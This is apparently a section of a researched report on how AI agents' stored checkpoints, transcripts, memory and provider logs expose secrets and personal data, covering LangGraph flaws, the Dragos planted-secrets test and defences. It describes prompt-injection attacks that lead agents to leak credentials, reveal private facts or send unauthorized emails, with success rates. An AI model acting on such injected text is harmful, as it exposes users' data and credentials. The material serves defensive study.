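Stored conversations have also become public without prompt injection. In July 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude chats had appeared in Google search results. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The exposure affected chats for which people had used Claude's "share" feature, which creates a copy to send to someone else.

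## What checkpoints and session transcripts record

Besides memory, agent software saves checkpoints, which capture an agent's state at one step, and session transcripts, which record its messages, tool calls and tool results. These records are often much more complete than a memory summary, and they can still contain a diagnosis or a password long after the session ends.

### Why agents save their state

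Suppose the health insurer's agent recommends paying a disputed claim, and an employee has to approve the payment. The employee may not see the request until Monday, so the software saves the agent's state, shuts the agent down and reloads the state when the employee answers.

LangChain, which makes the agent-building framework LangGraph, lists other uses for saved state. An agent that crashes can resume from its last completed step, and a user can return to an old conversation. A developer investigating why an agent made a mistake can replay the run from an earlier point or try a different course from there.

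These features save money on long tasks, which are expensive to restart, and let people undo an agent's actions, as they often need to. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Some organisations also want an audit record so that they can trace a payment or a software change to the request behind it.

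### LangGraph's checkpoints

In LangGraph, a developer defines the agent's work as a graph. Each node performs an operation, such as calling the model or running a tool. LangGraph works through the graph in "super-steps", and nodes scheduled for the same super-step run together. The developer turns on saving by adding a component called a checkpointer. LangChain's server software does this automatically.

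If the insurer had built its agent this way, the question about physiotherapy would leave the following records:

1. The software starts a thread, LangGraph's term for a session, under an ID that the insurer's code supplies. LangGraph saves an empty snapshot.
2. The member's question arrives, and LangGraph saves a snapshot that contains it.
3. The model requests the claim. The next snapshot contains the question and the tool call.
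4. The tool returns the claim, with the diagnosis and bank details. The next snapshot contains all of this as well as the earlier messages.
5. The model answers, and the last snapshot contains the whole exchange.

A snapshot also records which nodes should run next, any unfinished tasks and a link to the previous snapshot. LangGraph writes each node's output to a separate table as soon as the node finishes, so it can reuse that output if another node in the same super-step fails. The member's diagnosis would therefore be in that table as well as in two of the five snapshots.

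If the member comes back a week later and the software uses the same thread ID, LangGraph adds the new question to the old state. A developer can retrieve a thread's entire history, newest snapshot first. The checkpointer can also list the checkpoints of every thread it holds, and LangChain suggests using this for an administration or debugging page. Such a page would help the insurer's staff, but it would need access to every member's conversations.

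When a developer edits a thread's state, LangGraph creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged. If someone replaces an API key in a conversation with asterisks, the earlier checkpoints still contain the key. Deleting the thread removes its checkpoints and the separately stored outputs.

Wu and colleagues report that LangGraph has no default retention limit, so the saved history can stay indefinitely. LangGraph can encrypt everything it saves, but only if the developer sets this up and supplies a key.

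### How full snapshots multiply copies

By default, a LangGraph checkpoint contains the full value of every part of the state, including parts that have not changed. This adds up quickly in a long conversation. Suppose the software saves one snapshot per message and each snapshot contains every message so far. The number of stored message copies after n messages is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

A message that arrives in position j is in its own snapshot and every later one, which makes n − j + 1 snapshots. For a key that enters the conversation at message 5, the numbers are:

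| Messages in the session | Message copies in full snapshots | Snapshots that contain the key | Message copies if the software stores only changes |
|--|--|--|--|
| 10 | 55 | 6 | 10 |
| 40 | 820 | 36 | 40 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 96 | 100 |

A real agent won't match these figures exactly. Several tools can finish in the same super-step and share a snapshot, and LangGraph has a mode that saves only when a run ends, which produces far fewer snapshots. An agent may also shorten its history to save space. If it replaced the old messages with a summary after message 20, later snapshots would omit the key unless the summary repeated it, but the 16 snapshots from message 5 to message 20 would still contain it.

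The extra copies make little difference to an attacker who can read the database, since one copy of a key is enough. But they make a leak harder to clean up, because someone must find the key in dozens of snapshots, the table of outputs and any backups.

LangGraph can also store only the changes, using a feature called DeltaChannel, which is in beta and requires version 1.2 or later. DeltaChannel stores each new message once and puts a marker in the snapshot in place of the full list. To load the conversation, LangGraph starts from the most recent full copy and adds the later messages in order.

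Developers choose DeltaChannel for particular parts of the state, such as the message list. It does not come with a particular database. LangChain offers checkpointers for SQLite, PostgreSQL, MongoDB and Azure Cosmos DB, and does not describe any of them as storing only changes by default.

DeltaChannel saves space, but anyone who can read the whole thread can still rebuild the conversation. It also makes it harder to delete part of a history, because a recent snapshot may depend on messages stored much earlier. If a clean-up job removes those messages, the software can no longer rebuild the conversation correctly. For developers who don't yet need to trim such threads, LangChain considers leaving them alone the safest short-term option.

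### Other checkpoint designs

CrewAI is a framework in which several agents with different roles share a job. By default, it saves a checkpoint when a task finishes, but a developer can have it save one after every model call. Its checkpoints can include the agents' memory as well as the current job's inputs and results, so one file may contain information from earlier work.

Wu and colleagues put Microsoft Agent Framework in the same category as LangGraph and CrewAI. All three save what the framework itself manages, such as the conversation history, task outputs and pending steps, and leave out the files that the agent is working on. From this category, the study examines only LangGraph and CrewAI in detail. It also covers three systems that save files or whole computing environments:

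| System | What a checkpoint contains | When the software saves it | Default limit |
|--|--|--|--|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After every super-step | None |
| CrewAI | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory, shared state | When a task finishes | None, but the developer can set a maximum number |
| Hermes, a general-purpose agent | Project files | Before the agent changes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive | 20 per project and 500 MB in total |
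| Cline, a programming agent | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | None |
| E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud environments | Files and the working memory of running programs | When the developer's code requests it | None |

Checkpoints of files and environments can capture secrets that never entered the context window. Cline's snapshots cover the whole project folder, including files the programmer has not added to the project's own version history. An E2B snapshot includes data that programs have loaded into memory, so it could contain a database password that a program was using but never displayed. Developers can start several environments from the same snapshot, and each would begin with that password in memory.

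Wu and colleagues focused less on disclosure than on what goes wrong when an agent resumes from an old state after the outside world has changed. They showed, for example, that a LangGraph agent could make the same payment twice.

### Transcripts on a programmer's computer

Programming agents usually keep transcripts on the user's computer. Anthropic says Claude Code stores them as plain text in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. These transcripts contain everything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. They can also include the system prompt, the tool definitions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded. If the agent opens a .env file, the keys in that file go into the transcript.

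Claude Code does not encrypt the transcripts, so only the operating system's file permissions protect them. These permissions can keep out other users of the same computer, but generally not a malicious program that the user has started.

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, with several exceptions. It normally keeps a session of any age if the user started or last continued it in the Claude Desktop or Cowork app. It also pauses deletion if it can't safely work out how long to keep files, for instance because a settings file is damaged. Automatic deletion doesn't remove the notes in Claude Code's automatic memory or one type of diagnostic file that users can create to troubleshoot the program. That file contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held.

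Some users prefer to keep all their transcripts. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of them from Claude Code, called deleting them after 30 days a "nasty default behavior" and published a setting that delays deletion for 274 years. He wanted to keep them because he had turned one into a readable account of a project.

Anthropic also keeps data on its own servers. The standard period is 30 days for business customers. For consumers, it is 30 days, or five years if they let the company use their data to improve its models.

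Codex similarly lets users resume an old session, as OpenAI's *Codex Manual* explains. Resuming also restores the agent's plans and the user's earlier approvals, according to *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026).

Codex saves transcripts by default in a hidden folder in the home directory, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Users can turn this off or set a maximum file size, and Codex drops the oldest entries when the file exceeds that size. OpenAI's explanation of this setting does not mention encryption or deletion by age. Users who have not changed the defaults should probably assume that their old sessions are still there in readable form.

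A company can also have Codex send activity logs to a system of its choice for auditing, though this is off by default. The logs leave out the text of users' prompts unless the company chooses to include it, but they contain a snippet of each tool's output. A key that a command prints could therefore end up in the company's logging system too.

### Sessions saved in a Git repository

Some programmers share their transcripts with everyone who works on a project. Entire, an open-source tool, records sessions from Claude Code, Codex and other agents and links them to the code changes they produced, so a team can look up the request that led to a change. Entire stores the records in the project's Git repository, which holds the project's files and their past versions. It calls each record a checkpoint, although it consists mainly of prompts, transcripts and information about the session.

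Anyone who can read the repository can read its checkpoints, so the checkpoints of a public repository are public. By default, Entire uploads them when the programmer uploads code to a site such as GitHub. A team can turn off these uploads or choose a separate repository for the checkpoints.

Before saving a checkpoint, Entire removes text that looks like a credential. It searches for known formats and for strings that appear random, which works for most API keys but has several gaps:

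- A short or predictable password may get through because it matches no known format and doesn't look random.
- Entire does not scan images, so a screenshot of a customer's record stays intact.
- It does not look for personal data unless the user turns this on.
- An optional AI model can find names and addresses that the other filters miss, but it does not work with the storage format that newly set-up repositories use by default.

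Suppose one of the insurer's developers uses Claude Code to investigate a fault and pastes in a real claim along with the API key. Entire would probably remove the key, but with the default settings, the member's name and diagnosis would stay in the transcript, where everyone with access to the repository could read them.

Entire also keeps temporary copies of the source files on the programmer's computer, without removing secrets from them. It leaves out files that Git is set to ignore, which often include .env files. It does not upload the temporary copies, and normally deletes them after the next upload once the session has ended. Entire describes its redaction as "a safety net rather than a guarantee" and recommends a private repository for sensitive work.

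Many programmers use Entire with public repositories anyway. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of sessions that programmers published this way. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 54,000 checkpoints, 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The first release, in April, had fewer than a third as many sessions, from 205 repositories.

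These sessions include tool calls and their results as well as conversation. About 15% of the tool calls read a file, and more than 45% ran a command. Before releasing the dataset, Baumann and colleagues used automatic tools to remove credentials from it and personal information from the prompts and replies. They also left out images. This cleaning applies only to their copy, and the original checkpoints remain wherever the programmers published them.

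SWE-chat shows how many sessions programmers have chosen to publish, but it does not measure how many expose a secret. The programmers are unusual because they adopted a new tool early and work on open-source projects. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. All of the programmers agreed to publish their sessions, but a customer or colleague whose details were in a pasted file may not have agreed.

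### How secrets move into memory and logs

A credential that gets into an agent's memory can reappear in sessions unrelated to the original task. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (June 2026) tested this on OpenClaw and two variants. Claw-like agents run continuously on the user's computer, with lasting access to files, credentials and outside services.

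The researchers planted credentials with unique markers in each test environment. After the agent worked on a task, a program searched for the markers in nine places, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and log.

In 20 of the 406 tasks, the user asks the agent to investigate a connection problem, read the project's settings and save the main findings to memory. The agent copies the database password into its notes. The software loads those notes at the start of every later session, so the agent can reveal the password when asked what it found last time, even if no attacker has planted anything.

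These 20 tasks belong to a group of 60 about saved state, which also covers planted instructions and altered settings. Across that group, attacks succeeded in 10% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw and in 80% with GPT-5.1 Codex on NemoClaw, Nvidia's variant of OpenClaw. Success depended heavily on the model and the software around it, but these rates cover all 60 tasks, not just those involving saved credentials.

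Several agents may also share saved files. In another ten tasks, one agent reviewed a project's settings and wrote the results, including credentials, to a shared workspace. A second agent, started later for a different purpose, read those credentials as it loaded.

Codex has an optional feature that turns earlier sessions into notes. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex removes secrets from these notes, but OpenAI gives no figures on how well this works. The notes are separate from the transcripts, so removing secrets from the notes does not remove them from the transcripts.

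Logs can also return a secret to the agent's context. OpenClaw and its variants hide known types of credentials in the text they show the user, but write the same values in full to a log file. When a user later asks the agent to check recent activity for the cause of a fault, the agent can read the log and repeat the credentials in its reply.

The study tested this with ten tasks, scored from 0 (complete leak) to 1 (no leak). On SeClaw, a variant with extra security features, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.91. The software logged the credentials whichever model it used, so the difference came from how each model handled them.

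## How stored histories multiply the damage of a leak

A prompt injection works through the agent, so it can reach only what the agent can read. That includes the current context window and any memory the software has loaded into it. The attacker can reach other sessions through the agent only if it can search or open the store that holds them. Otherwise, the attacker needs a flaw in the software or a stolen credential.

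### What decides how many sessions an attacker can reach

Suppose the health insurer's software saves a checkpoint after every step, but the agent has no tool for searching the checkpoint database. An injection in the clinic's invoice can expose the member's current claim and, if the member has come back to an old thread, the earlier messages in it. It can't expose other members' conversations, however many the database holds.

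| What the attacker has | Sessions within reach |
|--|--|
| An injection, with an agent that can't read the store | The current session, plus anything the software has loaded from earlier ones |
| An injection, with an agent that can search or open the store | Every session the agent may read, usually those of one user |
| A flaw in the software that manages the store | Whatever the flaw lets through, possibly every user's sessions |
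| A credential for the store | Whatever the credential opens, possibly every user's sessions |

In the Memory Heist, Claude could search only one account's history. An agent that the insurer built for its own staff might be able to read every member's conversations, and one injection could then reach them all. Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep their transcripts as files on the user's computer, so an agent with permission to read that folder can open old sessions even if it has no memory feature.

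A stolen credential can remove these limits. The API key in the insurer's system prompt opens the claims database, so an attacker who obtained it could bypass the agent, including its instructions and tool permissions, and read every claim that the key can open.

### Flaws in LangGraph and LangChain

Two security companies found flaws that could expose stored conversations without involving the agent. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three that Check Point found in LangGraph's checkpoint software. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes three that Cyera found in LangGraph and LangChain, a more general framework from LangGraph's developer. One flaw appears in both reports, so there are five distinct flaws. The CVE numbers below identify them in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

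| Flaw | Conditions | What it exposed | Fix |
|--|--|--|--|
| SQLite checkpointer, CVE-2025-67644 (both reports) | A company runs LangGraph itself with the SQLite database, and users control the filter for searching saved history | All saved conversations in the database | December 2025, SQLite checkpointer 3.0.1 |
| Redis checkpointer, CVE-2026-27022 (Porat) | The same, with the Redis database | Saved history, through the same type of flaw | February 20, 2026, Redis checkpointer 1.0.2 |
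| Loading of saved state, CVE-2026-28277 (Porat) | The attacker can already alter the data that LangGraph loads, for instance through the SQLite flaw | Control of the server | March 5, 2026, LangGraph checkpoint library 4.0.1 |
| Saving and loading of LangChain objects, CVE-2025-68664 (Tokarev) | An application saves and reloads data that an attacker can influence | API keys and other secrets in the server's settings | December 23, 2025, LangChain core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
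| Loading of prompt files, CVE-2026-34070 (Tokarev) | An application accepts prompt settings from outsiders | Some text and configuration files on the server, which may contain credentials | March 26, 2026, LangChain core 1.2.22 |

The SQLite flaw did the most to spread a leak from one user's conversations to everyone's. A company might let people choose how to filter their own past conversations. LangGraph put part of that filter directly into a database command, so a user could change what the command did. In Tokarev's example, an employee who should see only their own conversations with an HR assistant retrieves everybody's.

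These are conventional software flaws, not prompt injections. The SQLite flaw is a case of SQL injection, the older attack that gave prompt injection its name. The attacker sends a request to the application without involving the language model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected the conversations. The flaw in saving and loading objects is a partial exception. Tokarev reports that a prompt injection can trigger it, because the injection can influence data returned with the model's reply. That flaw exposed the server's secrets, not its stored conversations.

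Neither company reports that anyone has used the flaws in a real attack. Other researchers found two of them independently in late 2025, which suggests attackers could have found them too. LangGraph's download count, more than 50 million a month, is a poor measure of how many companies were at risk, because the SQLite flaw also required a particular database and a history page with a filter that users could control. Tokarev describes SQLite as a popular choice for local use and development. LangChain's own cloud service uses PostgreSQL, and Porat says it was not vulnerable.

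Check Point reported its findings on November 19, 2025, and LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw about three weeks later. That fix stopped the server takeover Check Point had demonstrated, but LangChain did not repair the loading of saved state until March. Companies that run LangGraph or LangChain themselves have to install these updates. Tokarev recommends LangChain core 1.2.5 or later for both LangChain flaws, but the timeline in the same article lists the repair for prompt files under version 1.2.22, so 1.2.22 is the safer choice.

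### How many secrets one developer's history held

How much an attacker gains from a whole store of conversations depends on what it contains. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined the history of one developer at Intel, using every transcript on Khan's computer from Copilot's agent mode in the code editor VS Code. The transcripts contained 102,233 records from 45 work sessions between April and October 2026.

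A search for common credential formats found matches in 1,326 records across 16 sessions. Some of the search patterns were loose, such as one for lines that appear to set a password. Stricter patterns for access tokens matched 208 times in 11 sessions, but only five of the tokens were distinct, so each appeared about 42 times on average.

The agent did most of the copying. Of the 1,326 records, 44 were prompts from the developer, 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were arguments in the agent's tool calls. A developer who remembers pasting a key once could therefore badly underestimate how many copies exist.

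If an attacker can read one session chosen at random, the chance that it contains at least one of the tokens is

11 / 45 ≈ 24%

An attacker who can read the whole store gets all five. Between these extremes, the chance of finding at least one token in k random sessions is

P(k) = 1 − C(34, k) / C(45, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions from n, and 34 is the number of sessions without a token.

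| Sessions the attacker can read | Chance of at least one token |
|--|--|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 45 | 100% |

An agent that can open even a few old transcripts exposes much more than one limited to the current session. A search tool could increase the exposure, because an attacker can then choose search terms instead of picking sessions at random.

The totals also allow a rough estimate of how far the whole store multiplies the damage. Let sᵢ be the number of sessions that contain token i. The average number of distinct tokens in a random session is then

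E = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 45

Of the 45 stored sessions, 11 contain at least one of the 5 distinct tokens. Counting each token once for every session it appears in gives a total of at least 11, if each of those sessions contains one token, and at most 55, if each contains all 5. The average number of distinct tokens per session, E, is therefore between 0.24 and 1.22, so a leak of the whole store exposes between 4 and 20 times as many distinct tokens as a leak of an average session. Counting repeated copies would give a factor of 45 however the tokens were distributed, because that is the number of sessions.

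These figures describe one developer, and other people may be more or less careful with credentials. Real attacks also don't hit sessions at random. An injection is probably more likely to turn up in a long session that reads many files and web pages, and six of the 45 transcripts contained almost half of the data. If the long sessions also contained most of the tokens, the risk from a single attack would be higher than 24%.

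### Why copies matter less than working secrets

As with LangGraph's repeated snapshots, a thief who already has a token gains little from extra copies of it. The possible damage depends on how many different accounts the thief can access. If the developer cancels the token, every copy stops working.

Khan and Kumar K S do not report how many of the five tokens still worked, though they say the developer must replace the exposed credentials before sharing the transcripts more widely. Old stored histories may contain many credentials that no longer work. In the survey of MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, only about 9% of the secrets were valid.

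A single working credential can still do great damage, as an attack on Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, showed in early 2026. Tokarev describes the attack as an example of how credential theft spreads. In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured automated process and stole credentials. Aqua Security replaced some of them, but on March 19 a group called TeamPCP used the ones it missed to publish malicious versions of Trivy, which collected more credentials from the systems that ran them. The group then put malicious code into LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. The security company Mandiant reported more than 1,000 compromised environments.

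Personal information, unlike an API key, can't be replaced after a leak. The insurer can issue a new key in minutes, but a member's diagnosis from three years ago may still be true and private. Each stored conversation can also reveal something new, so the damage from leaked personal information grows with the size of the store.

### Facts that only several sessions reveal

A collection of conversations can also expose facts that no single conversation contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code of the programme they booked. In a third, the agent reads a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal that the user will attend counselling at that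 clinic on that date.

The researchers built a benchmark, MemJoin, from 288 invented cases of this kind. Each case links one person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. Three language models checked the cases. All three had to agree that no single session revealed the full fact, and at least two had to recover it from the complete history. So an attacker with one session could not establish the fact in any of the cases, while a capable attacker with the whole history could probably work it out in nearly all of them.

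The main test used no injection and measured how often an agent reveals the fact without being asked for it. The agent received an ordinary task that did not require the fact, such as writing a message about a new payment date, and an instruction not to volunteer private information. A case counted as a disclosure if the agent stated the whole fact in at least two of three attempts.

| What the agent could read | Cases with a disclosure |
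|--|--|
| No history | 0% |
| Up to five items from memory, with six different memory systems | 5.9% to 13.9% |
| The full history | 22.9% |

Memory systems lowered the risk partly by leaving things out. When the researchers supplied everything a system had stored instead of a selection, the disclosure rate rose for all six systems. But a memory system can also make a fact easier to state by merging clues from several sessions into one record. With a system called A-Mem, the agent disclosed the fact in 15 cases where it had not with the full history.

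Yang and colleagues then tested how much the links between records matter. They replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several records with different labels, which made it harder to tell that the records concerned the same person. In 207 cases, the service, place and date all remained visible, yet disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A filter that checks for sensitive words would have treated both versions as equally risky. The risk would be even harder to detect with a filter that checks each session when the software saves it, because the session that supplies the missing details may not exist yet.

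The percentages in the table come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that completed the task to the researchers' standard in at most about 20% of cases. Across seven open models of up to 31 billion parameters, the rates with retrieved memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. A current flagship model might be better at withholding such facts, but also better at inferring them.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of sessions. A store of 45 sessions contains 990 pairs and 14,190 groups of three. Almost all of these reveal nothing, but nobody can check them all when deciding whether a conversation is harmless enough to keep.

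### How old conversations can help a later attack

Stolen conversations may also make the next injection more likely to succeed. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who could read an innocent conversation between a user and an agent but not change it, and who could later place one injection in content the agent would read. The study assumes the attacker already has the conversation, so it measures how useful a leak is to an attacker but not how likely a leak is.

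The researchers used two existing benchmarks for injections against agents, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. These are the success rates:

| Attack | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|--|--|--|
| The benchmark's standard injections | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| ChatInject, an earlier attack | 32.3% | 85.8% |
| ContextLure, which uses the conversation | 33.8% | 87.3% |

(The study's abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo, but its detailed results list that number as the share of the user's own tasks that the agent still completed.)

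Knowing the conversation accounted for less than half of the improvement over the standard injections. ChatInject did almost as well without using the victim's real conversations. In a separate comparison, the full attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 38.0% for an otherwise similar version that drew nothing from the conversation. An existing prompt injection detector cut the full attack's success rate to 6.2%.

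The results also varied between models, from 11.2% for GLM-5.1 to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo. Han and colleagues used artificial conversations of five messages, whereas a real store might contain years of details about a person's work and contacts. Longer histories could give an attacker more information to use, but the study did not test this. On the present evidence, old conversations help an attacker a little, and the private information in them is the greater concern.

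### Copies at AI providers and resellers

Some copies of a conversation are outside the control of the company that runs the agent. Unless the insurer runs the model on its own machines, its software sends the context to a model provider at every step. If the insurer buys access through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, the request may pass through several companies, each of which can read all of it.

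A team led by the security researcher HD Moore tested whether anyone misuses these copies. The security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted secrets (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The test ran from July to November 2026, and the secrets included passwords, web addresses and access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The keys belonged to an empty account and each prompt had its own key (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026), so if someone tried to log in with one, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

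At least three providers showed signs of a break-in, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest intrusion dated to mid-July. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a fuller Chinese account, reports that in one case the intruders took every request the researchers sent during several short periods. Someone tested some of the stolen keys within hours. The intruders had no obvious way to tell test prompts from real ones, so they probably took other customers' data as well.

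In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, which tells a provider not to keep prompts and replies after processing them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the warning that "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The setting can't stop an intruder from copying a request while the provider is handling it.

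Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some online marketplaces send each request to the cheapest seller, who can turn on logging to read and keep what customers send. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to test servers the researchers had set up. Dragos did not name the marketplaces or link them to OpenRouter.

Systems at one Chinese AI company also extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models. They did so for about two thirds of the requests that asked for no data collection or no retention. Extracting a web address is less serious than stealing a password, but a private address can give access to a document.

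OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three unnamed providers and notified customers who might be affected. The company also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

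MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded on November 24 that its security monitoring had saved web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax switched this off for the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no other disclosure of prompts or replies to outsiders. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised customers who had used three of those models on its platform to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked and to cancel exposed credentials.

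Unlike the demonstrations against ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Moore's test provides evidence that real thieves take stored or forwarded prompts and try the credentials in them. The test did not involve prompt injection or measure how often agents disclose data. Because the two million prompts are not a random sample of AI use, it also can't show what share of ordinary conversations thieves have stolen.

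Stealing even one of an agent's requests can do serious damage, because each request usually contains the session so far. An intruder who captured a request late in the session could get the member's claim, the internal procedure and the API key together.

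## Which defences limit disclosure and its damage

The insurer needs controls in the model, on its replies, around its tools and in storage. A model that resists injections doesn't protect a stolen checkpoint database, and the agent can still email a diagnosis when that database is encrypted. The insurer also needs a plan for responding to any leak that happens anyway.

### Training the model to resist injections

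AI companies train their models against simulated attacks, and recent models resist most of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI updated in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built for this purpose. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

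OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules). In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2, its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections.

Success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Against an agent that worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

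If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The actual figure after 200 attempts was much lower, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. We therefore can't calculate the risk over many attempts from Sol's 3.77%, although the risk does rise with each one. OpenAI measured its percentages in its own test environments, so they don't show the chance of a break-in at a company like the insurer.

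### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Most training of this kind teaches a model to ignore instructions in outside content. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this can't be enough, because agents often have to act on what outsiders tell them. Suppose the insurer's agent receives an email, apparently from a clinic, saying that a member has agreed to share her diagnosis with a new specialist. The agent should send the diagnosis if this is true, but sending it would be a leak if an attacker made the story up, and the email reads the same in both cases.

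Their proof makes this precise. Let w₁ be the situation in which the claim is true and w₂ the one in which it is false. In each, the agent observes

O(w) = (z, u)

where z is the information it has verified and u is the rest. If O(w₁) = O(w₂), the agent must send the diagnosis with the same probability p in both situations. It wrongly refuses in w₁ with probability 1 − p and leaks in w₂ with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that never leaks in such cases also refuses every honest request.

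The agent can tell the two situations apart if it can verify the member's consent in the insurer's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that indistinguishable pairs of situations will always exist, since this depends on what each agent can check. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

Their experiments show how badly current agents judge such claims. An attacking model had the system prompt of an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could revise its emails up to 15 times in each of three runs. It got the assistant to send an email the user had not authorized in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases and on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. These tests measured unauthorized sending, not the disclosure of private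 data.

Existing defences did little against false claims of authority. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing emails with such claims from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, sent unauthorized replies to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. This result covers only one training method on an older model, so it does not show that such training backfires in general.

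A clear rule from the user helped more. In another test, which had no attacker, one email thread combined a permitted internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell to 12% and the other two models sent none.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and have ordinary software enforce a policy that outside content can't change. This does not refute the impossibility argument, since developers writing a fixed policy face the same choice about claims that nobody can check. For disclosure, though, the choice is often easy. The insurer has few good reasons to send a diagnosis to a new address because an email asked for it. It could refuse all such requests and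 have an employee handle the rare genuine one.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that if a system relies only on the text itself to decide what counts as an instruction, some input will fool it with a probability above zero. This rules out a guarantee based on training alone. The result is weak in practice, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any output, and the theorem applies equally to a model that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in a billion.

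### Secrecy instructions and AREA

An instruction to keep the system prompt secret costs a developer almost nothing and barely affects normal answers, but it gives weak protection. AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues built to counter attention drift, strengthens such an instruction with a "soft prompt". This is a short series of trained vectors, placed directly after the instruction where words would normally go. The model itself stays unchanged. Training looks for the soft prompt s that minimises

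L(s) = λₜLₜ(s) + λ_b L_b(s) + λᵤLᵤ(s)

Lₜ falls when the first token of a reply attends more to the secrecy instruction relative to the user's question. L_b falls when the model answers extraction attempts with a fixed refusal. Lᵤ falls when the model's answers to ordinary questions stay close to those it would give without the defence. The λ values set the weight of each goal.

Yang and colleagues compared AREA with other defences on 50 system prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with every score on a scale from 1 to 10:

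| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers | Consistency with the undefended model |
|--|--|--|--|
| Secrecy instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

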